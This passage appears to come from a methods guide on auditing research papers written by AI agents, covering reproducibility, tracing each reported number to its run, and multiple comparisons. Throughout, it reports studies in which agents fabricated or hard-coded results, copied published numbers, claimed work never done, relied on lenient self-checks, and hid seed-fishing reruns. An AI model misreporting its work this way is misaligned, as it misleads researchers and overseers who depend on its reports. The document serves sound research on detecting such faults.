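Those choices can matter a great deal. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six language models to analyse 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The task included a regression of each department's yearly reappointment rate on its number of appointments. Each model made ten attempts with every combination of two prompt styles and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), for 480 attempts in all.

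The estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign. Identical settings could give substantively different results, even at temperature zero. Much of the variation came from details of data preparation that papers seldom report. Models differed in which files they included, how they handled missing names, and how they sorted records, and so in which appointment they counted as a person's first.

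Most attempts found no statistically significant relationship, but a few suggested one. An agent whose only attempt was one of those few would have had a publishable finding that most other attempts did not support. The models in this study wrote their code without seeing its output or correcting it. An agent that can do both might be more consistent, though the one that Rewolinski and colleagues tested still varied from run to run.

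Rebuilding means writing new code from the paper's description. Agreement is strong evidence, because a programming error in the original is unlikely to recur in independent code. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the original or the new code may be wrong, or the paper may leave out a step.

Rebuilding is also much harder than re-running. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) deleted functions from the code of four machine-learning papers and asked agents running on models from 2024 and early 2025 to rewrite them from the text. The best agent recovered the results in 36.5% of cases with one function missing and 9.6% with two. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler and colleagues (2026) found that newer agents could recover a large share of social-science results from the text and data alone. Success depended on both the agent and the completeness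 of the paper. They suggest having an agent turn a paper into code and compare the output with that of the original code. This can help an auditor who has both the paper and the code find the step where they diverge.

### Re-running agents' own papers

Few studies have re-run the code behind papers that agents wrote. The most useful is in *ScientistOne*, by Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026). The team had five research agents, all using the same language model, write 75 papers on five problems in computer systems. They ran each agent's final program through the official scoring script and compared the result with the score in the paper. A score matched if it fell within 1%, or within three standard deviations of the script's own variation, whichever was larger. The team left out one problem because its score depended on the machine's speed, so each agent had 12 papers in this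 test.

The score matched in all 12 papers by ScientistOne, 11 by DeepScientist, nine by AI-Researcher, and five each by AutoResearchClaw and The AI Scientist v2. ScientistOne checks its drafts against its logs before finishing. The team that built it also designed the test, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

Several mismatches came from gaps in the record. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs relied on helper files that were missing when the team ran the programs in isolation. On one problem, AutoResearchClaw had used a modified copy of the scoring script, and on another, unseeded random choices moved the score by 2–3%. One program by The AI Scientist v2 tuned its settings only when a system variable had a particular value. It scored 26.26 with the tuning and 22.34 without it. None of these cases shows that an agent invented a score. However, four of the seven mismatches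 for The AI Scientist v2 arose because the paper reported the score of a different experiment. An auditor can discover this kind of error only by matching the reported numbers to runs.

Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, also studied agents' own papers, but by reading them. They rewrote eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, as research briefs and gave them to six agents, most of them running on GPT-4o or o3-mini. The agents produced 45 manuscripts, eight of them too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the other 37. Each of the ten then went to three human reviewers, who flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

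Despite MLReplicate's name, nobody re-ran the experiments, so the 59% reflects what experts suspected from the text. One of the agents, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments. Reviewers flagged its papers in 33% of reviews, the lowest rate among the four agents with accepted papers, though this may be luck because the sample included only a few of its papers. Still, reviewers who see only a manuscript have little chance of telling whether any experiments were run.

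### Agents as reproducers of human papers

Auditors will often have another agent re-run the code, so it matters how well agents do this. Most of the evidence comes from testing whether agents can reproduce papers written by people, so it doesn't show how often agents' own papers reproduce.

Alizadeh and colleagues built a benchmark called SocSci-Repro-Bench from 54 social-science papers. Each of its 221 tasks requires one result, such as a coefficient from a table. They ran all the code by hand three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. The exceptions were ten tasks for which the data were unavailable and the right answer was "No Data". They removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details from the files.

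Over three runs, Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) answered 93.4% of tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of papers. Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) scored 62.1% and 35.8%, even with extra guidance on fixing software problems. For 17.8% of tasks, Codex never got the code to produce an answer. When it did answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. The researchers already knew the code would work, so these rates don't show how much social science research can be reproduced.

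On 28 social-science papers from CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without those details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents probably achieved some of the perfect score by finding or inferring published answers without doing the computation.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they fixed in advance one central result, a tolerance and a limit on computing time. They grouped the papers by what the human authors had released. Four agents each tried every paper once. A language model graded the attempts from the logs and outputs, ignoring the agents' own verdicts.

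| What the human authors released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the code | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 15% |

Of the 400 attempts, 73 succeeded. The agents claimed 128 successes, and their errors went in both directions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes when the grader counted 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when the grader counted 27. In nine attempts, an agent reported a number it had found in the authors' files instead of computing one.

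A failed attempt to reproduce a paper in RECLAIM is weak evidence against that paper. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully and still got results outside the tolerance. No person had reproduced the papers on the same machines, so the researchers could not tell an agent's mistake from ordinary variation between seeds and hardware. In another 63, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents used only 29% of their computing budget on average in unsuccessful attempts, so most stopped long before they had to. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and stronger agents may well do better.

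An auditor can reduce the uncertainty of a re-run by having several agents or people attempt it independently, though they may disagree. In a 2026 event, 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 ICML papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers, while 266 reproduced fully.

### Prompts that expect success

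The ten "No Data" tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench test whether an agent will admit that it cannot reproduce a result. Alizadeh and colleagues gave each agent these tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only code and data. In the second, it also had the published paper. In the third, it had the paper and a prompt telling it to try defensible alternatives and choose results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper".

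| Correct "No Data" answers | Code and data only | With the paper | With the paper and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Codex | 100% | 90% | 60% |

When the agents went wrong, they tended to take a number from the paper and present it as their own result. Claude Code's whole decline came with access to the paper, with no clear difference from the prompt, while Codex's decline came mostly from the prompt. Each percentage is based on 30 answers to the same ten tasks, so the exact sizes of the declines are uncertain.

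The same prompt made Codex more persistent. Across all tasks, the share it left unanswered fell from 12% with the paper alone to under 1%, and its overall accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the prompt had helped and would miss that the agent had become worse at detecting results that could not be reproduced.

The auditor should ask the agent what the code produces, rather than ask it to confirm a result, and should tell it that "this cannot be done" is an acceptable answer. Agents benefit from a description of the method, and Kim and colleagues supplied one safely by removing every numerical result from the paper's text. The auditor can also withhold the data for a few claims. If the agent returns a number for one of those claims, it has copied or invented that number.

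### When the number reproduces but the claim is false

A paper's claim may be false even if re-running its code reproduces the reported score. In one problem from the study by Meng and colleagues, the task is to arrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation when reading it. A DeepScientist program raised its score by moving values between columns within each row, which scrambled the table. The re-run reproduced the paper's score because the official scoring script did not penalise the scrambling. Only two of the five language-model judges that checked the program for rule-breaking flagged it.

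A paper can also report the right score but misdescribe the method that produced it. DeepScientist's scores matched in 11 of 12 papers, but language-model judges found that only five of its 15 papers described the algorithm their code ran.

In the honesty example, re-running the agent's scripts would return 71% and 66% again. New seeds would give a similar gap, because method B would get half the training every time. Someone who rebuilt the study from a paper that didn't mention the shortened training would probably train both methods equally, and the gap might disappear. But they would still use the same test, which rewards knowledge as well as honesty.

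## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

Re-running an agent's code usually checks only the headline score, but most papers contain many more numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) counted 14,577 decimals and percentages in 99 papers by research agents, about 147 per paper. Each result among them is a claim that some run produced that value under the conditions the paper describes, and the auditor checks it by finding that run.

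### Four faults and what they look like in the files

A reported number is fabricated if no run produced it. The clearest sign is a script that contains the result before it is run. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such a script behind a paper on image recognition by the coding agent Kimi Code. The agent had typed benchmark scores into its program, which drew random values around them and presented these as the results of separate runs.

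In misattribution, an agent reports a real number but attaches it to the wrong thing. One agent studied by Alfaqeeh and colleagues reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 for its new method, but the agent's files list that value as the final fidelity of the baseline. Another agent reported an error of 0.045 that was actually a standard deviation from a different experiment.

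A paper can also report a number from the right run but misdescribe what that run did. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that credited a lower error to an extra input, an estimate of how likely each person was to receive a treatment, when its code actually used a different technique. The auditor has to read the code to find a mismatch like this.

Agents also report work they never did. Claude Code wrote that it had tested compiler optimizations on 87 benchmark programs, but Zhang and colleagues found only 20 in its files. An auditor can look for experiments in the paper that have no matching output in the record.

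Each fault calls for a different response. The auditor can correct a misleading description. If a number is misattributed, the auditor can replace it with the right one and check whether the claim still holds. A claim about work that was never done has to be removed unless someone does the work. Fabrication casts doubt on everything else the agent reported, so an auditor should be slow to allege it. A number missing from the files may come from another publication or from a calculation that the agent didn't save.

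### Fabricated results in 2025

Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated The AI Scientist in 2025 and, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, found manuscripts with hallucinated numerical results, and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions.

The same year, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, Claude Code reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. Later papers quote this as a rate of about 80%, but with only ten tasks the true rate could be from about 44% to 97% (95% interval).

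The agent's logs show that when a program crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often generated plausible data and carried on instead of reporting the failure. It did so even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. Human reviewers who read the papers noticed some of these cases. One pointed out that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. Language-model judges that could also see the code and logs found more of them.

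Chen and colleagues also had The AI Scientist v2 write papers on the ten tasks. Language-model judges flagged faked results in almost all of the papers, and human annotators confirmed the evidence. Both systems ran on models from the first half of 2025, so these rates are out of date. Auditors can still use the cause as a lead and start with whatever the agent did after a run failed.

### Three coding agents in May 2026

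By May 2026, the problem varied greatly from one agent to another. Zhang and colleagues gave three coding agents 13 computer-science topics and had each agent write three papers per topic, 117 in all. The agents chose their own questions and ran their own experiments. Two of the researchers compared every paper with its code, logs and results files.

| Share of each agent's 39 papers | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
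|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and files disagree | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Has false or inaccurate references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |

The first row counts wrong settings, such as a misreported learning rate, as well as wrong numbers, so it is not a fabrication rate. Codex's 5% is only two papers. Its rate was low partly because it tended to run small experiments and describe them as pilot studies, which left less to misreport. Kimi Code planned the most experiments per paper and spent the least time on each, an average of 4.1 hours compared with 13 for Claude Code.

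The misreporting was hard to detect from the manuscripts alone. An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, close to the 5.42 for a typical submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhang and colleagues did not check the human papers against their files, so their study can't show whether people misreport less than AI agents do.

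### Into the Unknown, October 2026

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on harder problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit. The agents' instructions included the rules of conduct, one of which required every number to trace to an entry in the logs.

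GPT-6-Astra graded each submission four times against a checklist. A submission had to meet every integrity criterion to pass the integrity check, and 114 of the 135 failed. Eleven of GPT-6-Astra's own 15 submissions passed, as did six of GPT-5.6-Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. No submission from the other six agents passed. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions.

The integrity check is strict because each submission must meet all of about 18 criteria. An agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the rest, would pass only about 40% of the time. But strictness doesn't explain the whole result, since the same six agents still never passed when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria.

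| Fault | Submissions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

One submission can have several faults, and many faults are small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-analysed the judgments, mention one paper that reported 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs show 320, and another that reported ten seeds when nine had run. Hard-coded results, the most blatant form of fabrication, turned up only twice. The 85 submissions with contradicted numbers are harder to classify, because a contradiction doesn't show where the wrong number came from.

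The breakdown attributes one of GPT-6-Astra's four failures to a false claim of completed work and one to the use of held-out data, and leaves at least two unexplained. None involved a contradicted number. However, GPT-6-Astra graded its own papers, and a second judge passed twice as many submissions in a sample of 30.

An agent can also report unfinished work as complete because its own check has a gap. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at sizes 6 and 7, but its launch script included them only at size 7. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but that program took its list of expected runs from the launch script. It reported "41/41" runs complete and no missing outputs, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept trusting this result in later reviews of its work.

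The count was correct for a list that the agent's own scripts generated, but an auditor should compare the outputs with the original plan. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

### Most unsupported numbers are somewhere in the files

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the files from Into the Unknown to find out where unsupported numbers come from. They sampled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each one. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The other 211 divided as follows:

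| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but described something else. The researchers estimated this share at 81% after adjusting for how they drew the sample. They did not class any of the six missing numbers as fabricated, because some came from earlier publications and others looked like the results of calculations the agent never saved.

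Automatically searching an agent's files for a reported value is almost useless as a test, because the files contain so many decimals that nearly any short number appears in them. The search accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 87% in the other. When the researchers altered each reported value slightly, so that it was certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry in the files.

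The same coincidences weaken the four-in-five figure. If most wrong values match something by chance, so would most invented ones, and an annotator could reasonably label them "wrong source". In one labelled example, an agent reported that its method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, and the matching log line recorded a step that took 1.57 seconds. The agent probably didn't copy the number from there. The label shows only that a value exists in the files, so some of the 47 may be fabrications or unsaved calculations. All the evidence also comes from one benchmark, and the annotators belonged to the research team.

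### A checker that compares the words around a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It works in six steps:

1. It extracts every decimal, percentage and number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column heading and caption. It skips numbers with only one significant digit.
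2. It collects every number in the agent's results files and logs, along with its label, meaning the file name and the headings or keys that lead to it. It ignores the paper, the agent's notes and the code, because a number that the agent typed there is no evidence that a run produced it.
3. It finds the entries that round to the reported value. For a percentage, 0.714 in a file matches 71.4% in the paper. It drops matches from long lists of raw data, which rarely contain a summary result.
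4. It scores how well each remaining entry's label fits the words around the reported number, and keeps the best score.
5. It repeats the search for ten decoys, which are nearby values in place of the real one, with the surrounding words unchanged.
6. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats all ten decoys. It calls a number "untraced" if no entry matches, and "unattributed" if something matches but the number fails either test.

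The score in the fourth step is:

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both together × words around the number)

The result is 1 if the two sets of words are identical and 0 if they have no words in common. A long label full of general terms scores lower because its extra words add to the count of distinct words.

Suppose the paper in the honesty example calls method A "contrast tuning" and says, "Contrast tuning reached a mean accuracy of 71.4% on the honesty test." But the five copies scored 68.2%, 69.8%, 71.4%, 72.0% and 73.6%, which average 71.0%, so the agent has reported one copy's score as the mean.

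A simple search accepts the claim because 0.714 appears in the results file. The checker also compares the words in the sentence with those in the label of the matching entry. The sentence has seven meaningful words: contrast, tuning, reached, mean, accuracy, honesty and test. The label also has seven: results, contrast, tuning, copy, honesty, test and accuracy. They share five words and have nine distinct words between them, so the score is 5 ÷ √(9 × 7) = 0.63, far above 0.12.

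The decoys run from 70.4% to 72.4% in steps of 0.2 points, leaving out 71.4% itself. Two of them match entries. The first, 72.0%, is another copy's score, and its label fits the sentence as well as the label for 71.4% does, at 0.63. The second, 71.0%, is the true mean. Its label has "mean" in place of "copy", so it fits better, at 6 ÷ √(8 × 7) = 0.80. Because 71.4% does not beat every decoy, the checker leaves it unattributed. If the agent had written 71.0%, its score of 0.80 would have beaten every decoy, and the checker would have certified the number.

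The checker avoided certifying the wrong figure here partly by luck. If the true mean and the other copies' scores had all been more than a point away from that figure, no decoy would have matched, and the checker would have certified it. The checker does better with numbers unrelated to the experiment. If the agent had invented 76.3%, the only match might be a log line such as "elapsed 76.3 s", which scores zero because it shares no words with the sentence.

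### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The researchers set the checker's thresholds before anyone labelled a number. The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). Most of the protection against misattribution comes from comparing words. The decoys protect against coincidence, cutting the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker would certify from 19% to about 1%.

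The trade-off is low coverage. The checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper and about a third of the traceable ones. Annotators judged 80 of the 126 uncertified results in the sample to be traceable. For a paper with 100 results, the checker would certify about 23, and perhaps two of those would be wrong. An auditor who called the other 77 false would be mistaken about roughly 44 to 55 of them.

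The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 18 cases, another entry, such as a log line with a vague label, scored higher than the right one. In 13, the right entry scored just below the threshold, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words lowered the match score. In the other six, neighbouring values matched equally well, as happens in large tables of similar results.

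A language model recognises more of the traceable numbers than the checker does, but it also accepts more unsupported ones. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers. It accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. Among the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, the model and the checker both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. It makes sense to run the checker first and have a language model sort what is left. A person should then trace any remaining number that supports a claim in the abstract.

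Across the 99 submissions, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, and between 8% and 17% of the numbers from each of the other seven agents. These results support GPT-6-Astra's good marks without relying on GPT-6-Astra as the judge, but they cover only four of its submissions.

Claude Opus 5.5's results are harder to explain. The judge rated the model's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied just two or three criteria about numbers to each submission. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that Opus 5.5 may get its headline figures right and be less careful with the rest. Until someone tests this, an auditor shouldn't assume that a paper's minor numbers are as reliable as its main ones.

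### Checks that read and run the code

The checker can certify a fabricated number. If a script like Kimi Code's saved its made-up scores to a clearly labelled results file, the checker would accept them, because it never reads the code. Two other auditing systems do read the code, but they rely on language models and cover fewer numbers.

| | Claim-to-evidence checker | ReAgent | ScientistOne's audit |
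|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers covered | Most decimals and percentages | Results it can re-run | The headline score |
| Reads the code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs the code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a language model | No | Yes | Yes |

Shen and colleagues built ReAgent, which works in two stages. It first lists a paper's claims, with the method, dataset, settings and reported value for each, and looks for the corresponding code. At this stage it can find hard-coded results, missing components, and components that exist but never run. It then runs the experiments, and is allowed to repair a file path or a software setting but not to change the method.

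ReAgent was tested on 96 sets of reports and code from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. The initial collection had 188 sets, but those with missing reports, code or data were left out, so the results describe the better-documented part of the collection. In 33 of the 96, the code reproduced the reported numbers. Eight of those 33 still had a fault that re-running the code could not reveal, such as a method that differed from its description. ReAgent found seven of the eight by reading the code.

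It also raised many false alarms. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it flagged 39 of the 96 in the reading stage, that 23 of those had a real fault, and that it missed five others that did. It got both stages right for 68 of the 96, compared with 34 for Codex without the two-stage procedure. ReAgent is therefore useful for deciding where a person should look, but a flag from it is not a finding of misconduct.

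ReAgent also separates "mismatched" results from "blocked" ones, which it could not fully re-run. In one case, the image-quality score in a report was 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66 because a file that should have contained a trained model contained a saved web page instead. ReAgent could therefore run only the last part of the experiment. It marked the result as blocked, because the lower score was not evidence against the original.

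Meng and colleagues, who re-ran the headline scores of ScientistOne and four other agents, also checked the code for rule-breaking, compared it with the paper's description of the method, and searched academic databases for every reference. All 337 of ScientistOne's references existed, but up to 21% of those in the other agents' papers did not. ScientistOne described its method accurately in 14 of 15 papers, compared with 20% to 80% of papers for the other agents. The audit covered only one score per paper, so it would miss a misattributed number in a secondary table.

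ScientistOne checks the remaining numbers while it writes the paper. In the first draft, it tags each factual claim with the log line, score file or reference that supports it. A program confirms that these sources exist and that the reported score matches the recorded one. A later step checks each claim in the full draft against its source and rewrites or removes those that fail. ScientistOne then strips the tags from the finished paper, so an auditor should ask for the tagged draft as part of the record.

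Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution of having a program insert each value from the results file instead of letting the agent retype it. They expect this to prevent most of the misattribution they saw. In the honesty example, a program set to insert the mean would have printed 71.0%, but the agent could still set it to insert the best copy's 73.6%.

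## Statistical-conclusion validity: counting everything the agent tried

A paper can contain only real, correctly labelled numbers and still mislead, because the agent may have picked them from hundreds of results and left out the rest. To judge a finding's statistical-conclusion validity, an auditor therefore needs to know how many results the agent could have picked from. A five-point gap that could be good evidence if it came from the agent's only comparison may be poor evidence if it is the largest of 150.

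An agent can create a false effect by analysing one dataset in many ways until one gives a significant result. It can also score many methods, or many copies of one method, and keep the highest score. In both cases, every number can be correct and every step defensible.

### Many analyses of one dataset

Specification search means trying several defensible analyses and reporting the favourable one. It is called p-hacking when the aim is a significant p-value. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

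Suppose there is no effect, and an agent runs *k* independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of *a*. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *a*, and all *k* avoid one with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

For 20 tests at the 5% level, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Tests on the same data are rarely independent. Two regressions that differ by one control variable tend to be right or wrong together, so 20 similar analyses produce at least one false positive less often than the 64% expected from 20 independent tests. The formula still gives a rough sense of how lenient an agent is. In Liu's simulated markets, Opus claimed success on 34% of the series without a signal, which is about what eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce.

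Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and led its answer with a link between more education and fewer leisure activities, at p = 0.019. Ten variables would make 45 pairs. If none of them were related and the tests were independent, there would be a 58% chance of at least one p-value this low. The agent did mention that it had searched all the pairs, so a careful reader could discount the result. Readers of a paper that reported only this correlation would lack the information to do so.

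Even a full count of the tests an agent ran can understate its freedom to choose among analyses. Suppose an agent plots the data, notices a few extreme values, and switches to a test that is less sensitive to them. It has run one test, but on different data it would have run another, which could also have produced a false positive. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". It helps explain how Luna, the agent that Gunsilius and colleagues tested, could report so many false effects from individually sound analyses.

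### The best of many noisy scores

Training the same method again with a new seed gives a slightly different score, so methods of identical quality rarely tie. The measured score of a method can be written as:

score = true quality + standard error × *z*

Here *z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If *n* methods are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest *z*. The largest of *n* independent draws is below *x* only if every draw is below *x*. This has probability Φ(*x*)^*n*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw is below *x*. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality.

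| Number tried | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level | Expected lead of the best of equal methods, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.25 |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 2.65 |

Suppose the agent in the honesty example had tried 150 variants of method A, training one copy of each. Suppose also that every variant's true score was 66%, the same as method B's. If scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best variant would score about 2.65 standard deviations above the true score, or 71.3%. The agent could then report a five-point improvement that does not exist. With five copies of each variant, the standard error of each variant's average would fall to 2 ÷ √5, or about 0.9 points, and the best variant would average about 68.4%.

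In most real searches, some methods are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the methods' true qualities and the errors in their scores are normally distributed, with standard deviations *t* and *e*, the expected genuine share of a method's lead over the average is *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *e*²). With *t* = 1 and *e* = 2, the share is one fifth, so a method that scores five points above the average is probably about one point better than the average method.

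*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two ways of searching for reward functions, which tell a learning program what to aim for. Using three seeds per task, CMA-ES, an algorithm that generates new candidates near those that scored well, found one that scored 0.707, and random search found one that scored 0.610. When the researchers rescored the top three candidates from each search on ten fresh seeds per task, the scores of all three from CMA-ES fell by 0.10 to 0.18, and the scores of all three from random search rose by 0.02 to 0.11. The best rescored candidate from random search was then ahead, at 0.632 to 0.596.

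Selection on noisy scores would explain why some scores fell but not why others rose, and the paper names the different seeds used for rescoring as another possible cause. The new scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used them to pick a winner from each group of three.

### Too few seeds

A test with too few seeds has low power, so it often misses real effects. Suppose method A is five points better than method B, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of four points. With five seeds per method, an ordinary t-test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. With 12, it would detect it just over 80% of the time. To detect a two-point difference that reliably, the agent would need about 64 seeds per method.

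Low power also inflates the effects an agent reports. With five copies per method and an observed standard deviation of 4, a gap has to reach about 5.8 points to be significant. If the true gap is two points, any gap that reaches this threshold is at least 2.9 times too large. An agent that runs many small experiments and writes up the significant ones will therefore exaggerate even real effects.

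Some agents may use the wrong sample size when they calculate precision. For a claim about training methods, the sample size is the number of trained copies, not the number of questions. If an agent trains one copy of a model with each method and asks each copy 5,000 questions, it can put a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points around the gap. That interval covers only variation between questions, so it would be just as narrow even if a different training seed would have reversed the result.

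Much of the research on agents themselves relies on too few runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It concluded that because most papers run each task once, reported improvements of two to three percentage points may be noise.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines seven methods for letting agents improve their own prompts, memories and tools. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the median noise was 3.5 to 4 points for each of three models. The paper proposes that such systems can generate improvements more easily than they can tell which of their changes are improvements.

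### Reused test questions

Training each variant with more seeds does not remove the error that comes from testing every variant on the same questions. A method with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about two points on a 500-question test, because the questions are a sample. An agent that tries 150 variants on this test and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck with these questions. If the variants' errors were independent, the winner would score about five points too high. In practice, variants tend to get many of the same questions right, so the excess is smaller.

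The agent can do this without training on the test questions. Both systems that Luo and colleagues probed did so when test scores influenced which experiment the systems chose.

### Repeating a run until the score rises

An agent can also search without trying anything new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, in which the research organisation Epoch AI tests whether an agent can make a machine-learning discovery comparable to one in a recent human paper. That human paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to invent a training technique that beat a strong baseline.

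Owen and Bye (2026) explain in a shorter article with the same title that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the researchers adjusted for its slower training and counted only the part of its method that the rules allowed. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. When they struggled to make progress, they launched near-identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. Ten such runs are enough to raise the best score by about one and a half standard deviations. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the effect on their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model). In its write-up, Fable 5 disclosed the reruns briefly and for just some of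 the metrics, while Sol left them out altogether.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes analysts who cannot find the right answer from those who can but give in to other pressures. The transcripts suggest a lack of integrity, but Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the agents' behavior was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. An auditor can correct the result without settling that question, by looking in the log for runs that differ only in seed or some trivial setting.

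InnovationEval has so far covered only one discovery, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. Agents in an experiment at Anthropic also picked favourable seeds, however. Newer models are harder to test on the same discovery because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not credit.

### Many analysts, one dataset

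Before AI agents existed, social scientists had already measured how much defensible analyses can differ. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found statistically significant evidence that they did, and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Such studies take months or years to organise, but with agents a researcher can repeat an analysis thousands of times and vary the instructions.

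Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets. These were the referee data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys on television news and political views. They fixed the quantity each analysis had to estimate, so that agents could not disagree merely because they measured different things.

Two Claude models and two Qwen models worked under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The fourth called for specifications that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking.

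In the election data, even analyses that passed a later audit differed on the direction of the effect. When the instructions encouraged p-hacking rather than scepticism, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher in the election data and 66 points higher in the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a comparatively modest difference.

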